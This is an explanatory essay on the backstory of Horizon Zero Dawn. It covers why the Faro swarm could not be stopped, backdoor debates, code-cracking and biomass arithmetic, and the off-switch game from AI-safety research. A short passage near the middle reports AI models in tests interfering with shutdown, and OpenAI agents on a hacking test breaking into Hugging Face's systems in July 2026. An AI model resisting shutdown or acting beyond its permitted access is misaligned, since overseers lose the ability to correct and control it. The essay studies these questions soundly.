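# The Faro Plague and GAIA: runaway machines and a divided AI in Horizon Zero Dawn

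## What happens in Horizon Zero Dawn?

*Horizon Zero Dawn* is an action role-playing video game set in the western United States about a thousand years from now. The Amsterdam studio Guerrilla Games developed it, and Sony Interactive Entertainment released it for the PlayStation 4 on 28 February 2017. A Windows version followed in 2020. The player controls Aloy, a young hunter who fights animal-shaped machines with a bow and a spear and wants to know who her mother was. During her search, she learns that an earlier civilisation built robots that consumed all life on Earth, and that an artificial intelligence, GAIA, later restored it. The game has sold more than 24 million copies. An expansion, *The Frozen Wilds*, came out in November 2017, and a sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West*, in February 2022.

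The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Horizon Zero Dawn* credits John Gonzalez and Ben McCaw as the game's main writers. Gonzalez had been lead writer on *Fallout: New Vegas*, another game about life after a catastrophe, and McCaw went on to direct the story of the sequel. According to PlayStation Blog's *6 storytelling tricks that sets Horizon Zero Dawn’s ambitious narrative apart* (2017), an interview with the team at launch, the overall story went through four major drafts before work on the script began. Gonzalez said that other studios tend to cut a game in half two days before the script is due, but that Guerrilla did not. The backstory is worth taking seriously as a piece of design because the writers had time to work it out and the studio wanted it to rest on plausible science.

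### The swarm and the end of life

By the middle of the 21st century, robots do much of the world's work and fighting. Ted Faro runs Faro Automated Solutions, which makes the Chariot line of combat robots. These robots can copy themselves, turn living matter into fuel and resist almost any attempt to hack them. Elisabet Sobeck, an environmental roboticist, used to work for Ted Faro.

In the autumn of 2064, one group of these robots stops taking orders. PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, the publisher's summary of the plot, attributes this to a "glitch" without explaining the cause. In-game recordings documenting the loss of control are dated 31 October and 1 November 2064. Faro calls in Sobeck and begs her for a fix, but the robots have no back door that would give anyone access. According to an account of the meeting by the gaming site Blizzard Watch, she calculates that the swarm will strip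 the Earth bare within 15 months, by early 2066.

Sobeck's plan, Zero Dawn, assumes from the start that everybody will die. Since nobody can stop the swarm in time, she proposes a fully automatic system that will outlast it, shut it down when it has nothing left to consume, and then bring life back. The public is falsely led to believe that Zero Dawn is a secret superweapon, and in Operation: Enduring Victory, military commanders send the civilian population to fight the robots to buy time for it. Sobeck's scientists are actually building GAIA, an AI with nine subordinate functions, each responsible for one part of the restoration. GAIA comes online within a month of the project's start, according to Horizon Wiki, an encyclopedia written by fans of the series.

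On 13 January 2066, with the swarm close by, the team prepares to move GAIA to GAIA Prime, the mountain base from which it is to run the system. Shortly afterwards, a seal on the base fails, and Sobeck goes outside to close it, cannot come back in, and dies. Horizon Wiki's *Elisabet Sobeck Memorial* reproduces her last transmission, which ends with her saying she wants to go home. Faro then erases APOLLO, the function that was to teach the new humans what the old world knew, and murders the project's leading scientists, the Alphas, leaving GAIA alone. According to Screen Rant, an entertainment site, the last living things, including those in the sea, die by 2068 at the latest.

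### The restoration

MINERVA, the subordinate function for breaking the robots' shutdown codes, eventually succeeds, and a handful of giant transmission towers send the codes around the world. Nobody can date this step with confidence. Horizon Wiki gives the time MINERVA needed as around 50 years, and its article on GAIA converts this to "circa 2116", but neither article cites a recording from the game for the figure. Another Horizon Wiki article gives 50 years as the time a supercomputer would need for just one of the swarm's sets of codes, which is a different claim and may well be the source of the MINERVA figure.

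Other retellings disagree about when the shutdown happened. Game8, a site of game guides, says MINERVA calculated for decades, Blizzard Watch says hundreds of years, and Screen Rant places the shutdown in the 23rd century. PlayStation's summary gives no year. *The Good News*, the recording in which the project's staff hear how the system will work, dates from before the extinction, so any figure in it can only be a forecast. The shutdown therefore falls some decades after 2066 at the earliest, and possibly as much as two centuries after. The difference matters little to the plot, and in either case the robots had run out of things to eat long before the shutdown.

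With the swarm inert, GAIA builds its own machines, many shaped like animals, to repair the soil, air and seas. If an attempt fails, a function called HADES wipes out the biosphere so that GAIA can start again. Once the planet can support them, GAIA grows animals and people from frozen embryos. According to Screen Rant, life returns in the 24th century.

The first new humans grow up in underground nurseries called Cradles. Because APOLLO is gone, the doors to their schoolrooms never open, and the robots that raise them can give them only a nursery-school education. As teenagers they walk out into a restored world they know nothing about. Their descendants form tribes that hunt GAIA's machines for parts without knowing who made them. GAIA responds by making the machines run from people.

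### The signal and Aloy

This arrangement lasts for centuries. Then, at 8:45 a.m. on 26 August 3020, a signal of unknown origin reaches GAIA Prime and turns the subordinate functions into independent AIs. HADES, which exists to wipe out a failed biosphere, immediately tries to take over the whole system and wipe out one that has not failed. GAIA cannot hold it off, so it overloads the base's reactor to destroy both HADES and itself. Before the reactor explodes, HADES releases a virus that dissolves the code tying the functions to GAIA, and all of them escape.

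GAIA's last order is for a Cradle in the Rocky Mountains to grow a clone of Sobeck, who becomes Aloy. GAIA does this partly out of sentiment and partly because Sobeck's genes open Zero Dawn's doors and allow a person to use the master override, which is built in to shut down or reset GAIA and its functions. According to Horizon Wiki, Aloy is born on 4 April 3021, a little over seven months after the signal. A serving robot leaves her outside the Cradle's sealed door, which the local tribe, the Nora, worship as a goddess. Some of the tribe's leaders think the baby is a gift and others think she is a curse, and they give her to an outcast, Rost, to raise.

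Meanwhile, with GAIA gone, the machines turn aggressive towards people, and new kinds appear that are larger and deadlier. The tribes call this the Derangement, but they don't know about the explosion that preceded it.

HADES survives but has lost the means to do its work. Sylens, a wanderer, helps it set up a cult, the Eclipse, in exchange for knowledge of the old world. The cultists, who take HADES for a god, dig up Faro's war robots. When HADES sees Aloy, now a young woman, through a cultist's device and finds that she has Sobeck's face, it orders her death. Killers attack the Nora's coming-of-age contest just after she wins it. Rost dies saving her, and she sets out to find who sent the killers.

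Aloy follows the trail through a series of ruins to GAIA Prime, where she recovers the master override. By then she and Sylens, who has fallen out with HADES, have worked out its plan. HADES intends to wake the swarm using the Spire, a tower outside the city of Meridian that once helped broadcast the shutdown codes. The robots would then destroy the biosphere. Aloy gathers the tribes to defend the city and fights her way to the Spire, which is already transmitting. She drives a spear carrying the override into the metal shell around HADES, and the signal stops. In a scene after the credits, Sylens catches what remains of HADES in a lantern-like cage because he still has questions for it.

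| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October to 1 November 2064 | Faro tells Sobeck that he has lost control of a swarm | Dated recordings in the first game |
| 13 January 2066 | The Zero Dawn team prepares GAIA for the move to GAIA Prime | Dated recording in the first game |
| By 2068 | The last life on Earth dies | Estimate in Screen Rant |
| About 2116, or the 23rd century | MINERVA shuts the swarm down | Disputed between Horizon Wiki and Screen Rant |
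| 24th century | Life returns | Screen Rant |
| 26 August 3020 | The signal arrives and GAIA destroys itself | A log in the game, according to Horizon Wiki |
| 4 April 3021 | Birth of Aloy | Horizon Wiki |
| About 3040 | Aloy defeats HADES | PlayStation puts the signal twenty years earlier |

### How players learn all this

Aloy learns this story out of order through her Focus, an earpiece from the old world that plays holograms, voice messages, emails and log files left by the dead. Gamepressure's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, a guide to the game, lists the holograms by where players find them, which gives a good idea of how gradually the game reveals the truth. At Faro's former headquarters, Aloy learns about the swarm. At a military base she learns about the superweapon, and for some hours of play she has as much reason to believe in it as the civilians did. She finds *The Bad News* and *The Good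 News* only at the project's own facility, along with three dated conversations between Sobeck and GAIA. GAIA's farewell message is behind the Nora's sacred door. The recording of the Alphas' murder comes last, at GAIA Prime.

The evidence for what happened consists of what particular people said at the time, and some of them were wrong or lying. The dates are exact for 2064 to 2066, when there were people to make recordings, and for 3020 and 3021, when GAIA's systems logged the signal and the birth. The game has very little information about the nine or so centuries in between, which is probably why the date of the shutdown is so confused.

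*The Frozen Wilds* and *Forbidden West* add to this record and overturn one part of it. HEPHAESTUS, the function that builds the machines, does not appear directly in the first game. Players first face it as an active enemy in the expansion, *The Frozen Wilds*, where a northern tribe calls it the Daemon. Aloy destroys the factory it has taken over there, but HEPHAESTUS escapes.

Only the sequel reveals who sent the signal. In January 2021, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction still described the attack on GAIA as an unsolved mystery. According to Horizon Wiki's *Extinction Signal*, the sender is Nemesis, an AI near the star Sirius that wanted to deny its creators a refuge on Earth. Nemesis meant to wake only HADES, and woke the other functions by accident. The dates are consistent with the distance to Earth. Nemesis begins broadcasting in January 3012, and the signal takes 8.6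 years to travel the 8.6 light years, arriving in August 3020. The broadcast lasts 17.22 years, which is about long enough for the signal to reach Earth and HADES's reply to return.

In the sequel, *Forbidden West*, HADES mentions that GAIA failed three times to restore the biosphere before it succeeded. A private group, Far Zenith, had launched a starship, the *Odyssey*, to carry people away from the dying Earth. In a message in the first game, which Horizon Wiki's *Odyssey Has Failed* reproduces, Sobeck reports that the ship was lost with everyone aboard. She was passing on in good faith what Far Zenith had told her, but in *Forbidden West* the passengers turn out to have survived, and they come back.

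### Three terms from AI safety

The plot contains two machine failures almost a thousand years apart. Weapons stop obeying their owners in 2064, and in 3020 parts of a system that had worked for centuries turn against the people it raised. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems doing what people want, have terms that help distinguish such failures.

*Misspecification* means giving a system a goal that differs from what its makers want, so the system does harm by pursuing that goal well. A call centre that pays its staff for every call they close will get short calls and unsolved problems, even if no employee cheats.

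*Goal misgeneralisation* is harder to catch because the makers trained the system with the correct goal, but it learned a different one, which shows only in new conditions. A dog whose owner praises it for keeping off the sofa may have learned to keep off only while somebody is watching, and the owner won't see the difference until he comes home early.

*Corrigibility* is a system's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. Even a system with an excellent goal might resist correction. A learner driver is corrigible if she lets the instructor brake, but not if she has disconnected the instructor's pedal because she is sure of the road.

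## Why could nobody switch the Faro swarm off?

The Faro swarm's robots obey deactivation codes, and they stop when MINERVA broadcasts the right ones decades after the extinction. In 2064, however, nobody had working codes, and deliberate design choices by Faro Automated Solutions blocked every other way of stopping the robots. Most were choices a real arms manufacturer might make, and each had a sensible military reason.

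### The Chariot robots

The company copied insects and sold its combat robots in swarms, each under a master unit. A swarm contains three types of robot. Scarabs are the fastest and have a flexible limb for repairs and fighting. Khopeshes are larger and slower and carry the heavy weapons. A Horus is a walking factory that builds Scarabs, Khopeshes and more Horuses during battle. According to BreezeWiki's *Horus*, a copy of a fan-encyclopedia article, the game's 3D model of a Horus is 292 metres long, including its tentacles. The tribes of Aloy's time call the three types Corruptors, Deathbringers and Metal Devils.

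The company called them all peacekeepers in its sales material. Twinfinite's *FAS Holograms*, a guide to the recordings in one of the company's bunkers, quotes a sales pitch describing the Horus as capable of "fabricating additional units to fill the ranks". A general would take this to mean that the army needs no reinforcements from home.

Horizon Wiki lists four abilities that set the Chariot line apart:

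- **Self-copying.** The software contains a full description of the robots' own structure, so they can repair and rebuild themselves and each other from memory.
- **Biomass conversion.** A patented system turns organic matter into fuel when the usual supplies are unavailable. Scarabs and Khopeshes normally collect the matter and bring it to the Horuses.
- **Seizing enemy machines.** The robots can take over the processors of an opponent's automated weapons. Another Horizon Wiki article gives this ability only to the Scarab, but since every swarm has Scarabs, the effect is the same.
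- **Encrypted control.** The robots accept orders only with the right codes, and a fictional quantum technique, "poly-phasic entangled waveforms", protects these codes. There is also no back door, meaning a separate way into the software that the maker keeps for itself.

### What the glitch was

In the last quarter of 2064, a swarm owned by the Hartz-Timor Energy Combine stopped responding to commands, attacked the corporation's staff, ignored shutdown codes and began to multiply. Sobeck analysed the swarm and found that it now followed only its own commands, and that biomass conversion, which the designers had meant for emergencies, had become its normal way of refuelling.

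Nobody in the story identifies the bug. Horizon Wiki gives a reference for almost every other step, but for this one it only puts the word "glitch" in quotation marks. It is also unclear how one customer's swarm led to a war against every nation. The fault may have spread to other customers' Chariot swarms, or the rogue Scarabs may have seized those swarms as they would any other enemy hardware.

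The robots' behaviour can be explained without a motive, since a machine programmed to copy itself and look for fuel would act the same way. Some retellings give them one anyway. Digital Trends, a technology site, describes the robots as sentient and says they wanted to replicate and survive "as any creature would".

The sudden change in a single swarm looks much more like a fault than misspecification, meaning a bad goal. A Chariot swarm's likely goals are to keep its ranks full, stay fuelled and defeat whatever attacks it, and a machine could plausibly pursue these too far. But swarms of the same design had been fighting for other customers without this happening, and a bad goal in their shared software should have caused trouble in more than one of them.

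The best explanation for the scale of the disaster is a fault in a machine that, as far as anyone can tell from the game, had no limits. When an ordinary drone loses contact with its pilot, it circles, lands or crashes, but the Chariot swarm kept fighting and building. No description of the robots mentions a maximum number of copies, a boundary they may not cross or a time after which they stop without new orders. The missing limits matter more than the fault, because every complex machine develops faults and its designers have to expect them.

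The swarm may have switched to burning living matter without a separate fault. Its rule was to do so when normal fuel supplies failed. Once it had attacked its owner's staff, presumably nobody delivered fuel any more, so the emergency never ended and the rule worked as written. The game doesn't spell this out, but if this inference is right, the larger accident contained a small misspecification. The designers wanted the robots to eat plants and animals only briefly, in a crisis, but wrote a condition that could stay true forever.

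### Commands, updates, force and hunger

Hartz-Timor's shutdown codes had no effect. A robot's software has to receive, check and carry out such a code, and that software had just failed. Factory machines avoid this problem with an emergency stop button that cuts power to the motors through a separate circuit, so it works even when the control program has crashed. Nothing suggests that the Chariot robots had anything similar. Enemy soldiers could press a button on the outside of a war robot, but an independent circuit could respond to a radio signal instead.

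According to BreezeWiki's *Ted Faro*, Faro next ordered his programmers to repair the software by remotely uploading a service pack, so that the owners could regain control. They had to remind him that this required a back door, which he had insisted on leaving out. PlayStation likewise says the machines had "no override to stop them".

Force failed partly because robots did much of the world's fighting by the 2060s, and the swarm could seize them. Automated armies sent against the swarm ended up reinforcing it, which left the most modern armed forces with the least to fight with. This is a large part of why Operation: Enduring Victory had to put civilians on the front line.

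The other reason was that any surviving Horus could build a new swarm, so an attack would have had to destroy every one. People destroyed some of them. One lies across the ruins of the Golden Gate Bridge, and documents in *Forbidden West* suggest that a warship rammed it at full speed as a last resort. But the remaining Horuses replaced losses faster than people could inflict them, and there were thousands by the time of the shutdown.

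An enemy can stop most armies by cutting their supply lines, because a tank without fuel is useless within days. Biomass conversion lets the Faro swarm avoid this weakness by turning living things into fuel, and it works as long as anything is alive nearby. Biologists would have to judge whether a living planet could really fuel such a swarm, but in the story it does.

Running out of food didn't destroy the robots either. According to Digital Trends, they went into a kind of hibernation. They would have used any forest GAIA planted among them as fuel, so even a plan that gave up on saving anyone then alive could not begin the restoration until MINERVA had broken the robots' codes and shut them down.

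### Would forty supercomputers have been enough?

Nobody could crack the swarm's deactivation codes in time. In a recording that Horizon Wiki quotes, General Aaron Herres, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains that with the codes "we could shut them all down", but that "cracking a code set would take half a century". Sobeck estimated that the world had 15 months.

An obvious objection is that more supercomputers could have found the codes in time to save the world. MINERVA gets the codes by brute force, trying one possible code after another, and this work is easy to divide. If a second computer takes half of the list, the search takes half as long. If one supercomputer needs 50 years, or 600 months, then 40 could finish in 15 months, and 100 could finish in six, while there is still something left to save. The TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers already has 500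 entries today, and a civilisation that had automated most of its work and its wars would surely own more.

The objection depends on what Herres meant, and he doesn't mention a supercomputer. The single supercomputer comes from Horizon Wiki's article on the Chariot line, while its article on the machines has "supercomputers". A general planning the defence of the planet would presumably count every computer he could get. If all the world's computers together would need half a century, the plan requires forty times as many computers as exist, and the objection fails.

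Herres also mentions "a code set", which suggests that there were several. Ten sets would take 400 supercomputers, and a separate set for each of a thousand Horuses would take 40,000. Horizon Wiki's *Horus Energy Cells* reproduces a message that Aloy receives late in *Forbidden West*, which attributes the shutdown to "MINERVA's decryption regime during the 21st and 22nd centuries". "Regime" sounds like a long programme of work on many codes, but a single 50-year search that began in 2066 would also have ended in the 22nd century. The dates do count against retellings that put the shutdown in the 23rd century or have MINERVA calculating for hundreds of years.

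The robots may have kept changing their codes, but this alone would only have doubled the average search time. If forty supercomputers needed 15 months to try every possible code, they would find a fixed code within that time, and in half of it on average. If the code kept changing, each guess would have the same small chance of being right as the one before, and the average search would take 15 months. Forty supercomputers would then have about a 63 per cent chance of finding a current code before the Earth was bare, and 200 would have a better than 99 per cent chance. Changing codes would be a much stronger defence if every robot changed its own separately, or if the codes changed again before anyone could broadcast them. Broadcasting a code quickly would have been difficult, because MINERVA needed giant transmission towers to reach the swarm, and somebody would have had to build those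 within the 15 months as well.

Fifty years is a strangely short time to break encryption that is supposed to be better than military grade. An ordinary phone today can protect its data with a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need around ten trillion years to test them all. In 50 years, it could get through all the values of a key of only about 90 bits. The comparison is loose, since the game's quantum technique is made up, but it suggests why the writers chose 50 years. They needed a code that humanity could not break in 15 months but that MINERVA could break afterwards. Each extra bit doubles the time, so with ten more bits GAIA would have had to wait roughly 50,000 years on a dead planet.

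The plot is consistent with the calculation only if Herres's estimate already includes most of the world's computers or the swarm used many sets of codes, which the game could have established with one more line of dialogue.

### The argument about back doors

If the company had kept a way in, nobody would have had to break any codes. Many security experts would have sympathised with its refusal to keep one, even though that looks insane in hindsight. Their best-known statement on the subject is *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2015). At the time, American and British officials wanted technology companies to guarantee that investigators with legal authority could read encrypted messages. The paper argues that no one knows how to do this safely.

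One of its reasons is that companies would have to give up good security practices, such as destroying a key right after use so that a thief who breaks in today can't read yesterday's messages. Another is that giving outsiders access makes a system more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws for attackers to find. Finally, whoever holds the keys becomes the most attractive target, because an attacker who steals them can open everything.

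In a real case in Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping function in a mobile network's equipment, which was meant for the police, to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

A master key to every Chariot swarm would have been far more valuable to steal than a prime minister's phone calls, because the thief could have turned the robots on their owners without breaking any encryption. If the only choice had been between a backdoor to the whole system and no backdoor, leaving it out would have been defensible.

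But another choice was a command that could only stop the machines. Abelson and colleagues were writing about access to private messages, and a stop command is much less dangerous in the wrong hands. A thief who used it would leave the robots standing still. That could make a customer lose a war, which is a serious objection and probably the one buyers would have raised. Still, the damage would be limited, unlike the damage from a swarm that nobody can stop.

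Engineers also know how to make a key harder to steal. Since 1979, cryptographers have had a method for splitting a key among several people so that, for example, any three out of five must agree before it works. Phone makers already accept a similar risk with software updates, which a phone installs only if they carry the maker's digital signature. A stolen signing key would be a disaster, but a phone the maker can't repair is worse. Faro's programmers needed a similar update mechanism when he asked for his service pack, and most engineers would not call that a back door.

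An even safer design would make the robots stop by default. Suppose each robot needs a new signed permission every 30 days and shuts down without it. An enemy would have to jam its radio for a month to disable it, and a swarm that broke away from its owners would run for a month at most. The timer would have to be separate from the main software, so that one fault could not disable both. It would also have to depend on a part that a Horus can't make, or the robots could build copies without it. This design would have been less convenient for customers, and the company might have lost some sales. The security argument is a good reason to refuse a backdoor, but it doesn't justify building a self-copying weapon with no dependable way to stop it.

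### Would a machine let people use the switch?

A machine that people have no means of switching off differs from one that works to prevent them from doing so. Both keep running, but they need different remedies, just as a mechanic can help with a lorry whose brakes have failed but not with one whose driver refuses to brake. Films about robots tend to be about machines that resist being switched off.

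The Faro swarm seems to have had faulty controls rather than a will to resist shutdown. The right codes shut it down, and MINERVA's systems could then switch the robots on and off. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the robots were already dormant when the codes arrived and couldn't have resisted. The swarm had also ignored Hartz-Timor's codes, which were presumably valid before the glitch. The game leaves open whether the glitch cancelled those codes or the swarm received a valid order and refused it.

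A working switch isn't enough to stop a machine that can make its own plans, because the machine might disable it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell use a small mathematical model to work out when a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone. The robot wants whatever is good for a particular human, but is unsure whether the action it is considering is good for her. It moves first, and can act at once and bypass her (for instance, by disabling the switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

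Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the human knows which case she is in, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Because she has information it lacks, the robot does best by leaving the switch in her hands, even without a special rule about obedience.

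The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9. If it is completely sure, both are worth 10, and it has no reason to keep the switch working.

All this assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she gets it wrong with some fixed probability *e*, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. In the original example, waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. With one mistake in ten, this is still 4.6. It falls to zero when she is wrong about 43 per cent of the time, and beyond that the robot would do better to switch itself off. A confident robot can afford far fewer of her mistakes:

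| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who makes no mistakes | Human error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, expecting a single mistake from her is enough to make the robot bypass her. It would do so for what it believes is her own good, but it could be wrong about that even when it is certain.

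The original paper made particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and how people make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops them and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers players who see only part of the situation. In the example above, a human who can't tell a good action from a bad one can rely only on the average, which is −2. Since that is below 0, she will always switch the robot off, and waiting is worth 0. If the robot has seen proof that the action is good but can't show it to her, waiting loses the 10 points she would have wanted.

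This kind of uncertainty probably would not have saved the world from the Faro swarm on its own. In the model, the robot exists only to serve one human, who can always reach the switch. On a battlefield, many people would like to switch a combat robot off, including the enemy. A robot that let anyone do so would be useless as a weapon, so it has to check who is giving the order, which brings back the problem of codes and who holds them. A weapon that people can safely stop needs both a command that still gets through when something has broken and software that has no reason to block it. Sobeck, who had seen what happens without a master override, built one into GAIA.

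Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that, in tests, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### The agents of July 2026

Groups of real AI systems have also escaped their operators' control. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills.

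Unlike a Chariot swarm, these agents had no fuel supply or factories of their own. People operated the computers they ran on and could end the programs or cut the connection without the agents' cooperation. Once OpenAI knew its agents were probably responsible, it moved to contain them.

Faro knew his robots were out of control but had no way to stop them. OpenAI always had a way to stop the agents, though cutting them off would have been much harder if they had copied themselves onto computers that OpenAI didn't control.

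## Could such a swarm really consume all life?

Sobeck gives the world 15 months, and the figure is less absurd than it sounds. A population that copies itself grows according to the formula

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is its size at the start, t is the time that has passed, T is the doubling time and N(t) is its size at time t. After one doubling time there is twice as much of it, after two there is four times as much, and after ten about a thousand times.

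The swarm feeds on all living things. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that they contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry living matter is roughly half carbon, so life on Earth weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes without its water. The estimate could be off by a factor of 1.7, but that would change the answer by less than one doubling of the swarm.

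The game doesn't give the weight of the first rogue swarm. Suppose it was 10,000 tonnes. To turn all life into an equal mass of robots, it would have to grow to about a trillion tonnes, which takes 27 doublings, or one every 17 days. If it burned most of its food and grew only to 10 billion tonnes, it would need 20 doublings, one every 23 days. A first swarm ten times as heavy would have only slightly more time for each:

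| Starting mass | Final mass | Doublings needed | Doubling time over 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tonnes | 1 trillion tonnes | 27 | 17 days |
| 10,000 tonnes | 10 billion tonnes | 20 | 23 days |
| 100,000 tonnes | 1 trillion tonnes | 23 | 20 days |
| 100,000 tonnes | 10 billion tonnes | 17 | 27 days |

Nearly all of the growth comes late. In the first row, the swarm has reached only 2.5 per cent of its final size when three months remain. Even if the defenders in Operation: Enduring Victory had destroyed half of all the robots in a single day, they would have gained only 17 days. Slowing the copying, for instance by keeping the robots away from metal, would have helped more.

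### Metal and appetite

The formula holds only while the swarm has everything it needs. Living matter supplies energy and carbon but very little metal. Even at a generous 100 grams of iron per dry tonne, all life on Earth contains about 110 million tonnes of iron. A 10-billion-tonne swarm of steel robots would need roughly ninety times as much.

The swarm could get the rest from cities. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain more than 30 billion tonnes of steel, so the swarm could reach 10 billion tonnes by scrapping about a third of it. It could not reach a trillion tonnes, because the robots would have to smelt most of the steel from ore at about 20 megajoules per kilogram, which alone would use up all the energy in the biosphere, about 2 × 10²² joules. Only robots made mostly of carbon could become that numerous.

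But a 10-billion-tonne swarm couldn't consume life fast enough. A modern battle tank at full power burns fuel at very roughly 60 watts per kilogram of its own weight. At that rate, the robots would need about 13 months at full size to burn all living matter. To meet Sobeck's deadline, they would have to reach full size within two months, doubling every three days.

On paper, the swarm could consume all life in 15 months if it turned nearly all the metal in civilisation, perhaps 35 billion tonnes, into robots. It could double every 16 days for a little over eleven months, then spend just under four months burning everything that was left.

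The game shows a much smaller swarm. Aloy's world is full of rusting cars and girders, which a swarm short of metal would have taken. Horizon Wiki puts the number of buried Scarabs and Khopeshes in the millions. If there were also 5,000 Horuses, each as heavy as a 100,000-tonne aircraft carrier, the whole swarm would weigh a little over half a billion tonnes. If these robots burned fuel at the rate tanks do, they would need about 20 years to consume all life.

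The machines could kill plants much faster than they could use them as fuel, by crushing them or setting forests on fire. But a machine that is only looking for fuel has no reason to do this, and every forest fire destroys fuel it could have used later.

### Getting everywhere

The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away. To get there in 456 days, the robots have to cover 44 kilometres a day. If they never stop, that is a slow walking pace of less than two kilometres an hour.

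The swarm must finish eating the last forest by the deadline, which is harder than just reaching it. In the 17-day scenario, half of all the eating happens in the final 17 days. If the robots advanced from one place as a solid ring, eating everything as they went, they would have to cover half the planet in that time, advancing almost 600 kilometres a day. A swarm that started in one place would therefore have to spread thinly over the whole world early on and then multiply everywhere at once.

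A swarm could spread worldwide much more easily from several starting points. With a hundred spread evenly over the globe, the longest journey would be about a tenth as long as from a single one. This favours the idea that the glitch spread to other customers' swarms, which would already have been on several continents.

### Grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler described machines that eat the living world decades before the game, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things atom by atom. He warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This scenario became known as grey goo.

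Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to put numbers on it. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. His smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. With enough of everything and no distance to cover, its descendants would turn the biosphere into copies of themselves and sludge in about two hours. He then works through what would slow them down:

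- **Distance.** Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one release point. From a hundred evenly spaced points, they would need three days.
- **Materials.** The designs of the time used more sulphur than living things or rocks readily supply, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Aluminium and titanium are common in rock but almost absent from living things, so machines made of them would have less reason to attack life.
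- **Regrowth.** Plants grow back, so the replicators have to remove somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year to stay ahead. A swarm that finishes in 15 months easily exceeds this.
- **Waste heat.** Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules of heat. If too many worked at once, they would boil or burn their own food. Keeping the warming to about 4°C, roughly the level he thought climate monitoring would pick up immediately, would stretch the process to about 20 months.

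Freitas's estimate of 20 months can't be used to check the game's 15, even though the two are close. He chose 4°C of warming because he was interested in detection, and replicators that didn't need to avoid detection could work faster. In his table, the final doubling takes about four months if the Earth's average temperature rises to 27°C. He also assumes twice as much living carbon as Bar-On and colleagues do.

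Freitas's time limit of 20 months at 4°C of warming implies about 5 × 10²³ joules of heat. By his estimate, burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, a fifth as much. Freitas concedes that living matter may not contain enough chemical energy to convert all of the biosphere, but his time limit still counts heat that a swarm living on biomass could never produce. The 35-billion-tonne swarm of tank-like robots, running at full power, would add about 1 per cent to the heat the Earth gets from the sun. By Freitas's temperature formula, that would warm the planet by about 1°C, so waste heat would not have saved anyone from the Faro swarm.

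Freitas was fairly optimistic. Every scenario he examined gave people time to notice the replicators and fight back. Defenders can build their machines in advance and don't have to spend effort on copying them, and wrecking a complicated machine is easier than making one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, repeats his view that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

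In the game, people notice the swarm almost at once, but this doesn't help them because nobody has prepared a defence and the swarm can capture the robot armies that should have provided one. Readers of Freitas's work saw this kind of gap when the paper came out. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an online mailing list, thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but had several concerns. A reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that the battles in the paper were too simple for a real arms race. The criticism is fair and applies directly to a weapon like the Chariot line.

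Drexler himself later played the danger down, calling the scenario an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004). He and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, had argued that factories which don't copy themselves are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. He pictured such a factory as a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He still held that no physical law forbids runaway replication.

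Drexler's argument depends on incentives, and it is much weaker for weapons. A manufacturer of ordinary goods gains nothing from a product that forages and breeds, but an army benefits from robots that need neither fuel deliveries nor replacements, which is what Faro Automated Solutions sold. Drexler wrote that he should have given grey goo a duller name and suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which describes the Chariot line well. Freitas also thought that such machines were very unlikely to arise purely by accident. The company deliberately designed its robots to forage and replicate, and only the loss of control was accidental.

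The sequel moves closer to Drexler's original picture. The gaming site Game Rant describes a scene in *Forbidden West* in which Aloy watches a swarm of microscopic robots strip every trace of life from the area around them. It takes place at the Greenhouse, a laboratory where Faro's company developed robots that turn plants into fuel. Tiny machines would ease the appetite problem, because small things have more surface area for their weight and can digest faster, as bacteria do, but they would still need a source of metal.

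### The robot that was to run on twigs

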